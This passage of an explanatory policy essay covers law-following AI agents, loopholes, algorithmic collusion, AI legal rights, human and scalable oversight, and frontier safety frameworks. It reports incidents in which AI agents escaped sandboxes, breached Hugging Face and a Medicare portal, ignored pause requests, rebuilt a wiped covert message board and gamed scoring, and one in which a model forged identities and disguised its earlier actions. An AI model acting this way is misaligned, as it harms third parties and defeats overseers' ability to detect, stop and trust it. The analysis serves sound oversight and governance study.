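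Agents also break the law without any pressure. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives them harmless requests that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU law, and finds that stronger models do not reliably behave more lawfully. It checks single actions, so it would miss an offence spread over several innocent-looking steps, which is probably the kind that matters most for an agent that is good at long-term strategy.

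### Harm within the law

Even if developers solved all these problems and built an agent that never broke a law, it could still do a lot of harm. Bruce Schneier's hypothetical AI system, which looks for loopholes to achieve "maximum profit legally", would satisfy the simplest version of law-following AI.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave language models goals to pursue in simulations governed by real historical regulations. People had already found and closed many of the loopholes in these regulations. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models rediscovered 61.25 per cent of these known ones. The models may have recalled some famous loopholes from their training data, but they also found new ones, and when the researchers patched the rules, the models adjusted their schemes to fit the new wording. The study used Qwen3-30B, which was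 far from the most capable model available.

Tax law offers especially large rewards for this skill. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme asked models to check American tax-minimising strategies, complete unfinished ones and invent others. The researchers say one of the strategies was entirely new. They think this could help tax agencies look for abuses before taxpayers use them.

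The number of open loopholes in the law depends on how quickly people find them and how quickly the legislature closes them. If taxpayers find 4 important loopholes a year and the legislature takes two years to close each one, about 8 are open at any time. If AI raises the rate of discovery to 40 a year, about 80 are open. To get back to 8, the legislature would have to close each one in about ten weeks. AI could draft the amendments in an afternoon, but elected representatives would still need time to debate them.

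Courts can act against loopholes without a new statute. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, set up a company for only a few days so that she could receive valuable shares and pay less tax. She had followed the wording of the rules on company reorganisations, but in 1935 the Supreme Court made her pay because the reorganisation had no business purpose. Many countries now have general rules against tax avoidance that allow courts to do the same.

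Broad legal standards are harder to evade than precise rules, since a scheme has to satisfy a judge as well as the text. They also make the law less predictable for honest people. A judge who needs weeks to assess each scheme could not keep up with thousands of agents producing different ones, although AI might also help assess them.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests designing agents to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording, perhaps by giving them what H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct. Some professions already have rules of this kind, such as the ban on lawyers making frivolous claims. The paper also proposes using law-abiding AI systems to look for loopholes in existing laws so that legislatures can close them.

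People will often disagree about a law's purpose, however. A tax relief for research may exist to encourage inventions, to attract companies from abroad or to please an industry that lobbied for it, and each purpose would allow different claims. Lawyers also routinely exploit loopholes for their clients, usually without breaking any professional rule. An agent that gave up legal tax savings would cost its owner money, so most companies would choose a competing agent that claimed them unless every agent had to meet the same standard.

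### High prices without an agreement

Two AI agents can harm customers together even if neither exploits a loophole. Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each earns 10 per period if both charge high prices and 6 if both charge low prices. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 for that period. Each firm keeps its price high until the other lowers its price, and then charges the low price forever.

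Let d be the weight a firm puts on the next period, so that if d is 0.9, earning 10 next period is worth 9 now. Keeping prices high is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). Undercutting brings 15 now and 6 in every later period, which is worth 15 + 6d/(1 − d). High prices last if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 15 + 6d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A firm that undercuts gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later period, so a reasonably patient firm does better by not undercutting.

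Fast algorithms make high prices easier to maintain. If the rival needed two periods to react, the undercutting firm would earn 15 twice. The condition would become d² ≥ 5/9, so d would have to be at least about 0.75. A shopkeeper who checks competitors' prices once a month gives them much more time to profit from undercutting than software that checks every few minutes.

This calculation shows that high prices can last, but low prices might be just as stable if two firms started with them. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether algorithms would reach high prices. They let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs received only past prices and their own profits as information, had no instructions to cooperate, and could not communicate. They learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price,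 the other cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

Those programs needed a huge number of rounds to learn this, which few real markets would provide. Language models seem to need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that models instructed to seek long-run profit reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found some evidence outside the laboratory, among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software.

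Competition law mainly bans agreements. The American Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Two petrol station owners who watch each other's signs and separately decide not to start a price war normally break neither law. Courts have hesitated to ban this because they can hardly order a firm to ignore prices that everyone can see. Investigators usually prove a cartel with messages or records of meetings. Two pricing agents acting separately may produce neither, but the vending-machine agents that proposed minimum prices to each other left plenty of evidence.

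Designing AI agents to obey the law would not solve the problem of collusion, because they could keep prices high without breaking any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* acknowledges that legal alignment can prevent collusion only if the law covers the harmful conduct.

Since 2025, American courts and legislatures have dealt mainly with companies that use the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same program, holding that the separate licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, and could train its models on competitors' private data only if it was at least a year old.

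New York passed a law in October 2025 banning landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices, and makes lawsuits harder to dismiss early on.

These measures would help most where one software company acts as an intermediary between competitors, as RealPage did. They would do much less about two firms' agents that each watch public prices and separately learn that price wars are unprofitable. If both firms used the same general-purpose language model, a court might consider it a shared algorithm under the California law, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or pressure.

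In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain kinds of pricing algorithm directly. A regulator could run a firm's algorithm in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the algorithm retaliates in a way that discourages future cuts. A regulator cannot do this with a human manager. Telling such retaliation from ordinary competition would be difficult, because a firm in a healthy market also lowers its price when a rival does.

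### Duties without rights

Human law normally applies to people or to organisations that act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues want to make AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would impose duties on them and treat some actions as their own, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* finds that such arrangements already exist and compares them with entities in Spain that have no legal personality, such as an unaccepted inheritance, which tax law can treat as a taxpayer.

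Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency. For example, a corporation can make contracts and answer for them in court even if people doubt it has a conscience. On this view, a legislature could give an AI agent legal duties without first settling whether it is conscious or morally responsible.

Giving AI agents legal duties could help courts hold their owners liable. Under the American rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, the employee must first have committed one. It is harder to show that an AI agent has committed a wrong if it has no duties. If the law gave the agents in Kolt's start-up example a duty not to defraud investors, a court could find that they had breached it and then decide whether the founder should pay.

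Many offences also require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues dispute the claim that AI systems cannot have mental states, and they also think courts could use a functional equivalent. A court might ask whether an agent had information showing that a statement was false, and whether it chose the statement because it would attract money. The agent's records could make this easier to establish than for a human defendant, if they accurately reflected how it reached its decision.

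### Who pays for the harm

When an AI agent causes harm, the company that deploys it can be made to pay instead of the agent itself. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline compensate the passenger.

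Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, fears that making AI systems legal persons would give companies a better version of this excuse. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman would rather strengthen the liability of people and companies, require them to be able to trace what their systems did, and make them show that they can pay.

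Requiring owners to show that they can pay for harm their agents cause also affects how careful they are. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and its owner has $5 million. The expected harm is $1 million, but the owner expects to lose only $100,000. A safety measure that cost $300,000 and halved the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the owner only $50,000, so the owner would not buy it. If the owner had to insure against the full $50 million and the premium matched the risk, the measure would reduce the premium by $500,000, which is more than it cost. This depends on insurers being able to judge how dangerous an agent is, which is difficult for a new kind of agent with little history.

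Developers and users can reduce different risks. A developer can train a model not to falsify records, and a user can avoid giving it a sales target that no honest agent could meet. Holding only one liable would give the other too little reason to be careful. New EU rules on producers' liability for defective products explicitly cover software and are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

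Harder cases arise when an agent does something that no developer or user asked for. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie says that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any person or company. This seems more like a gap in enforcement than a reason to blame the model, because a legislature could make developers responsible for what their systems do during tests.

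### The case for giving AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should have some private-law rights, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Their main reason is human safety, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

An AI system's goals might conflict with people's. People might then want to switch it off or change its goals, and it might want to attack first to prevent that. Suppose each side gets 5 if neither attacks and 2 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 7 and the victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 7 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0. So both attack and get 2, although both would prefer peace.

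Contracts could change this by making peace more valuable. If trade is worth an extra 3 to each side as long as neither attacks, peace brings each side 8, more than the 7 from attacking. People and AI systems could begin with small exchanges and build up trust, but only if the AI systems could rely on people to pay what they promised. The systems would therefore need courts that will hear their claims and property that nobody can take away at will. A promise never to attack would be much harder to enforce than a series of small contracts.

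Even in this example, peace is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, getting 2 instead of 0. More importantly for strategically superhuman systems, the argument depends on how much they gain from trading with people. If trade were worth only 1 to the AI system, it would get 6 from peace and 7 from attacking. A system that could do almost everything better than people might still save some time by trading with them, but that benefit could be small compared with what it could take by force. The proposal may therefore be least effective against the most capable systems.

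Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but thinks none should do so yet. Courts can trace the people behind a corporation, whereas even an AI system's developers may not understand why it acted. He also thinks existing law lets AI agents do business, since software can conclude contracts on a person's behalf and the law treats the result as that person's act. This answers the commercial argument for AI rights better than the safety argument, because such contracts protect the owner and give the AI system no reason to avoid conflict.

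Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors cite Salib and Goldstein's idea as a possible way for people and AI systems to make credible commitments, but stress that law-abiding design does not require any rights. A court could fine an agent that owned property, but Kolt's doubts about whether punishment would influence an agent still apply. If AI agents could sue in their own names, a better strategist might flood a rival with cheap lawsuits without needing anyone else to act as plaintiff.

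Property rights would also let an AI agent turn a small but lasting advantage into great wealth without attacking anyone, and the law would then protect that wealth. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant AI agents these rights might therefore reduce the risk of violent conflict but make it more likely that humans lose influence peacefully.

A legislature could limit this by letting agents control only a capped fund. Some scholars whom Chesterman discusses find a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage and trade with although the master legally owned it. Chesterman calls slavery the darker source of arguments for AI personality. A creditor who sued over the slave's debts could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the fund. Unless the law kept developers liable for the rest, a capped fund for AI agents would protect them in the same way, which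 is the practical danger that worries Chesterman.

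## Human supervision of systems that judge better than their supervisors

Developers can't yet show that an AI agent obeys the law for its own sake, so most plans for controlling AI keep a person in charge of it. That person may be there to make decisions more accurate, like a loan officer who notices that a system has misread an applicant's income, or to keep authority with people, so that the bank can refuse a loan or switch the system off even if the system is usually right. These purposes can conflict when the system judges better than the person, because leaving the system alone may produce the most accurate decisions but means that people no longer make them.

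### Does a human reviewer improve accuracy?

In the Kickstarter tournament, no team of people and AI beat the best model. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, accuracy, measured by rank correlation, fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining two strong models raised it to 0.77, but that small gain may have been chance. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor never had the opportunity to see the model's analysis or challenge it. An investor and a model working together might have done better.

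Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company adds a human judge to a machine that judges better than the person, and its decisions get worse. They think people would contribute more before the evaluation, by choosing the question and gathering the information, and after it, by acting on the forecast.

Larger reviews of the evidence found a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. Measured by Hedges' g (the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores), human–AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. According to the breakdown in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), working together raised performance by 0.46 where people were better than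 the AI and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better.

The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI combination would beat about 70 per cent of unaided people's scores but only about 36 per cent of the stronger party's.

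The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first. It rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. It also uses the results to decide which performer was better, and because luck affects those results, the comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. But data extraction errors alone are unlikely to explain a shortfall that appears in two largely separate sets of studies.

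Supervision is difficult partly because people don't know when to trust the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. In another study, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. People also discount correct AI advice.

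In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this finding is exploratory, but it makes sense. In the market-entry example, a salesperson could find out which customers are unhappy with the incumbent, and an AI system could use that to estimate the chance of a price cut. The salesperson would then add information rather than a second estimate of the same probability.

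### When a second forecast helps

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a better one's forecast. Suppose an AI system and a sales director each predict how many customers will sign. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the AI's errors have a variance of 1 and the director's have a variance of 4, so her typical error is twice as large. If their errors are independent and the firm gives her forecast a weight of w, the variance of the combined error is

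(1 − w)² + 4w².

An equal average (w = 0.5) has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. The best weight is 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The director therefore helps if the firm gives her only 20 per cent of the weight.

The result changes if the AI and the director make similar mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same market report. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance increases by 4ρw(1 − w), and the best weight for the director becomes (1 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, this weight is zero, so the firm should ignore her forecast. An equal average would then have a variance of 1.75.

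The tournament's result is consistent with this. If the combined ranking was roughly an average of the two, a score of 0.67 implies that the investor's and the model's rankings had a correlation of nearly 0.6. The best weight for the investor would then have been only a few per cent. This is a rough calculation from thirty projects, but it suggests that no weighting would have made the team much more accurate than the model alone.

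The director's forecast adds less as the AI improves. Suppose the variance of the AI's errors fell to 0.25 while hers stayed at 4. Even if their errors were independent, the best weight for her forecast would be about 6 per cent, and including it would reduce the variance only from 0.25 to about 0.24. If the correlation between their errors were above 0.25, giving her forecast any positive weight would make the combined forecast worse than the AI's alone.

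To choose how much weight to give the director's forecast and the AI's, a firm would need a record of both forecasters' past errors, which it seldom has for rare strategic decisions. If the director knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a customer promised her yesterday to sign, she should give the AI that information and let it revise its forecast.

### Keeping the power to decide

People can have good reasons to keep authority over a system that judges better than they do. Suppose an AI system correctly estimates that entering a new market is worth 2.6 million dollars to a firm on average. The board might accept that estimate and still refuse, because a price war could bankrupt the firm and put 400 people out of work. The board has to decide how much risk to take with other people's jobs, and an accurate forecast isn't enough to make that decision.

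To have real authority, a reviewer must be able to understand what the system is about to do, detect when something is wrong, block the action, and reverse it if the problem appears only later. Understanding the action doesn't require following every step of the system's reasoning. A manager can understand that an agent is about to sign a three-year contract with one supplier, and what would happen if that supplier failed, without knowing how the agent chose the supplier.

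Catching an AI system's mistakes without overruling its correct decisions gets harder as the system gets better. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes. She improves the results only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about 5.6 per cent of its correct decisions (0.1 × 0.5 / 0.9). If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. Most careful people would wrongly overrule more than that, so reviewing every decision would probably make the results worse.

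To reject a system's decision, a supervisor needs time to review it and another way to get the work done. A reviewer with 400 decisions to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may have a legal right to reject any of them, but if rejecting one means doing the work herself, she will mostly click "approve". Her firm would do better to let routine orders proceed without her review and give her an hour for each contract that it could not easily cancel. This would also limit the harm from her mistakes, since she would overrule the system much less often.

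### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes a version of these requirements law. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, as the radiologists did. For some systems that remotely identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

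None of the duties in Article 14 apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The first of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the amended text as of 27 July 2026.

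The article requires that overseers be *able* to do these things, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A company could give a reviewer training, a clear display and a working stop button, and she might still miss nearly every serious mistake. A regulator could check this by adding known errors to her ordinary work and counting how many she finds. If she found only 3 out of 100, her oversight would be hard to call effective.

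The Act also leaves out many strategic uses. Annex III does not list setting a company's prices or deciding whether to enter a market, and the Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. An AI agent could therefore hold considerable economic or military power without Article 14 requiring anyone to oversee it.

### Using AI to supervise AI

If a person can't judge an AI system's work unaided, a second AI system might help. It could point out errors, break a large task into pieces that people can check, or watch an agent's actions and alert someone. AI researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working as the supervised systems get stronger.

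One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Suppose an AI fund manager writes a 1,000-page analysis claiming that a pension fund is safe. Its opponent says an error in the analysis hides a serious risk. The judge can't check 1,000 pages, but she can make the opponent say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about roughly one page, which she might be able to check.

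This works only if the dispute can be narrowed to something the judge can evaluate. It would fail if the risk came from how all 1,000 pages fit together, if both systems missed the risk, or if both had a reason to hide it.

Published measurements are encouraging mainly when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. Without help, AI judges answered correctly 48 per cent of the time and human judges 60 per cent. Debates raised these figures to 76 and 88 per cent. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, which is reassuring given how persuasive AI systems have become.

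A strategically superior system would have more information than its supervisors and would also reason better from the same information. The evidence for debate is weaker when the gap is in reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak AI judges with stronger AI debaters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges always did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that might have been assigned to argue for the wrong answer. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer alone.

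In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They modelled oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and considered chains in which each trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10.0 per cent of the time when the task was to find malicious code. These figures are extrapolated from simplified games, so their exact values matter less than the estimate that debate would fail about half the time even in this favourable setting.

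People can still help supervise systems that judge better than they do. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise computer code. The models found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of people and models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer false reports.

Tests of debate usually need questions with known answers, which strategic decisions rarely have. A test based on the venture tournament could avoid this problem. Two AI systems could argue before human managers about which of two live projects will raise more money, and the result would be known within weeks. If the managers' rankings after the debates scored close to the best model's 0.74, debate would have let them use judgement better than their own. If they stayed near the 0.19 that managers scored without help, debate would be hard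 to rely on for anything more complicated.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and most were based on an unreleased research model. They were trying to improve their scores on test tasks, many of which they could not solve. The incident is therefore a good test of whether people could detect and stop AI agents doing something nobody had asked for.

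OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. On 12 May, during training, an agent left the first message on what became an unauthorised message board, although the agents were supposed to work separately. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

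On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board, but the managers in charge did not know how important it was. The agents had rebuilt it by 8 July, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, and it made its role public the next day.

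METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days to examine the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's monitoring tool.

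OpenAI's staff had only some of the abilities a reviewer needs. They detected strange behaviour as early as May and had the power to stop the evaluation in June. But they didn't understand what they had found, or the people who understood it didn't tell the people in charge. They also couldn't fully reverse the damage, because the agents quickly undid the repair and nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of private data.

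The incident shows failures of containment and detection, but does not by itself show that the agents were better strategists than people. In some ways they were poor strategists. Most already had the answer they needed for their test, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would require more. According to OpenAI, they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

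The agents were also not too intelligent for people to understand. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which any reader could have recognised as a warning. In Rost's terms, this capability asymmetry was bounded, since people could judge what the agents had done once they looked. But they looked too late, which shows that human supervision can fail well before AI systems become strategically superhuman.

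After the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the agents' reasoning and found that complex forms of cheating had increased during training. Some of the cheating had earned rewards because the automatic scoring checked only the result. The monitors were useful, but OpenAI had improved them after learning what to look for, so their success is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of misconduct.

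An AI monitor might join in the misbehavior it is supposed to catch. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents, and sometimes adopted them. A monitor that reads messages from the agents it supervises could be influenced in the same way. Developers could reduce this risk by building the monitor on a different model and restricting how agents can communicate with it.

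OpenAI responded by restricting access to the model, delaying some training and improving its monitoring and isolation. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, when people had their best chance to prevent the attack.

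### The Medicare portal

Detection was much slower in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said its "review found no evidence of patient records being accessed", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

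Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament, which also show what happened during the delay. The article puts the access in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. With both dates in Australian time, the gap is 83 days.

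| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Nobody noticed the access when it happened. OpenAI found it in a later review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one second per run, a person would need more than 30 years to read a billion of them, so people could not have done this review without software. The government's systems did not detect the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

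OpenAI then took about a month to report what it knew, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it four days later. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, an agency that checks its inbox once a day may not read a warning until after the weakness has been exploited.

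This incident is even weaker evidence of superior strategy than the attack on Hugging Face. An agent with an ordinary research task got past one website's protection, and there is no sign that it hid from its overseers or planned beyond the task. The incident went undiscovered for weeks because nobody was looking in the right place.

The legal response shows another gap. HeadTopics reports that the access broke no Australian law. The police had not opened an investigation, but they said this was because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty.

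On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". The recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), says only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would support a reporting requirement, and that its staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

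A reporting deadline would help only after someone had discovered the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of its internal record, the 29 days in the table would have become 3, but the Prime Minister's office would still have learned of the access roughly 66 days after it happened, instead of 92. Avoiding most of the remaining delay would have required a person or monitoring system to notice the agent in June.

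## Capability thresholds, audits and limits on delegated authority

If people may take weeks to notice that an AI agent has done something wrong, it makes sense to limit in advance how much harm it could do. Developers mostly try to do this with capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. The main alternative is to limit delegated authority, the power to decide or act that people or institutions give an AI system. None of the thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is based on how well a model carries out a strategy over months or years, so limits on authority may have to be the main protection against harmful long-term strategies.

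### What the companies' frameworks cover

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the dangers of their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises safeguards if a model has it.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, covered persuasion, with a "critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed this category and kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that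 persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions from society as a whole.

The criteria suit bioweapons much better than AI systems that gain power through strategy. A system that persuaded officials, won contracts and made itself hard to replace might gain great power without causing any deaths along the way. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

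OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning and the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect that version.

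In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI has since returned to harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets three tiers of risk each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it has no tiers for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand. This is partly right, because a laboratory test can't show how many people will listen to a system. But Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers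 can measure persuasion in conversation, and a developer could use such a test to decide how closely to monitor a model.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuasion. According to Anthropic (2026), its legal compliance framework does cover manipulation, although a summary the company published in December 2025 left manipulation out.

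| Framework | Persuasion or manipulation | Autonomy or loss of control | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary (2025) | No | Research topic only | Two thresholds |
| OpenAI, legal (2026) | Yes, without tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Part of loss of control |
| Anthropic, voluntary (July 2026) | No | Yes, for systems with extensive access | One threshold with two triggers |
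| Anthropic, legal (as of July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not a separate category |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework comes close to benwr's definition of a strategically superhuman agent, closer than anything else in these documents. It describes a model that carries out most complex projects better than the most expert people, works alone for long periods, hides its plans from monitors and can gain resources "against active countermeasures". But OpenAI calls the tier exploratory and names no test for it. Its voluntary framework treats "long-range autonomy", which includes deceiving people when a plan requires it, only as a subject for research.

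### What a threshold for strategy would need

A usable threshold needs a task, a human baseline, a result that triggers it, and a consequence. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has all four. The task is improving AI models, and the baseline is the speed of progress in 2024. A model would trigger the threshold if, for example, it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

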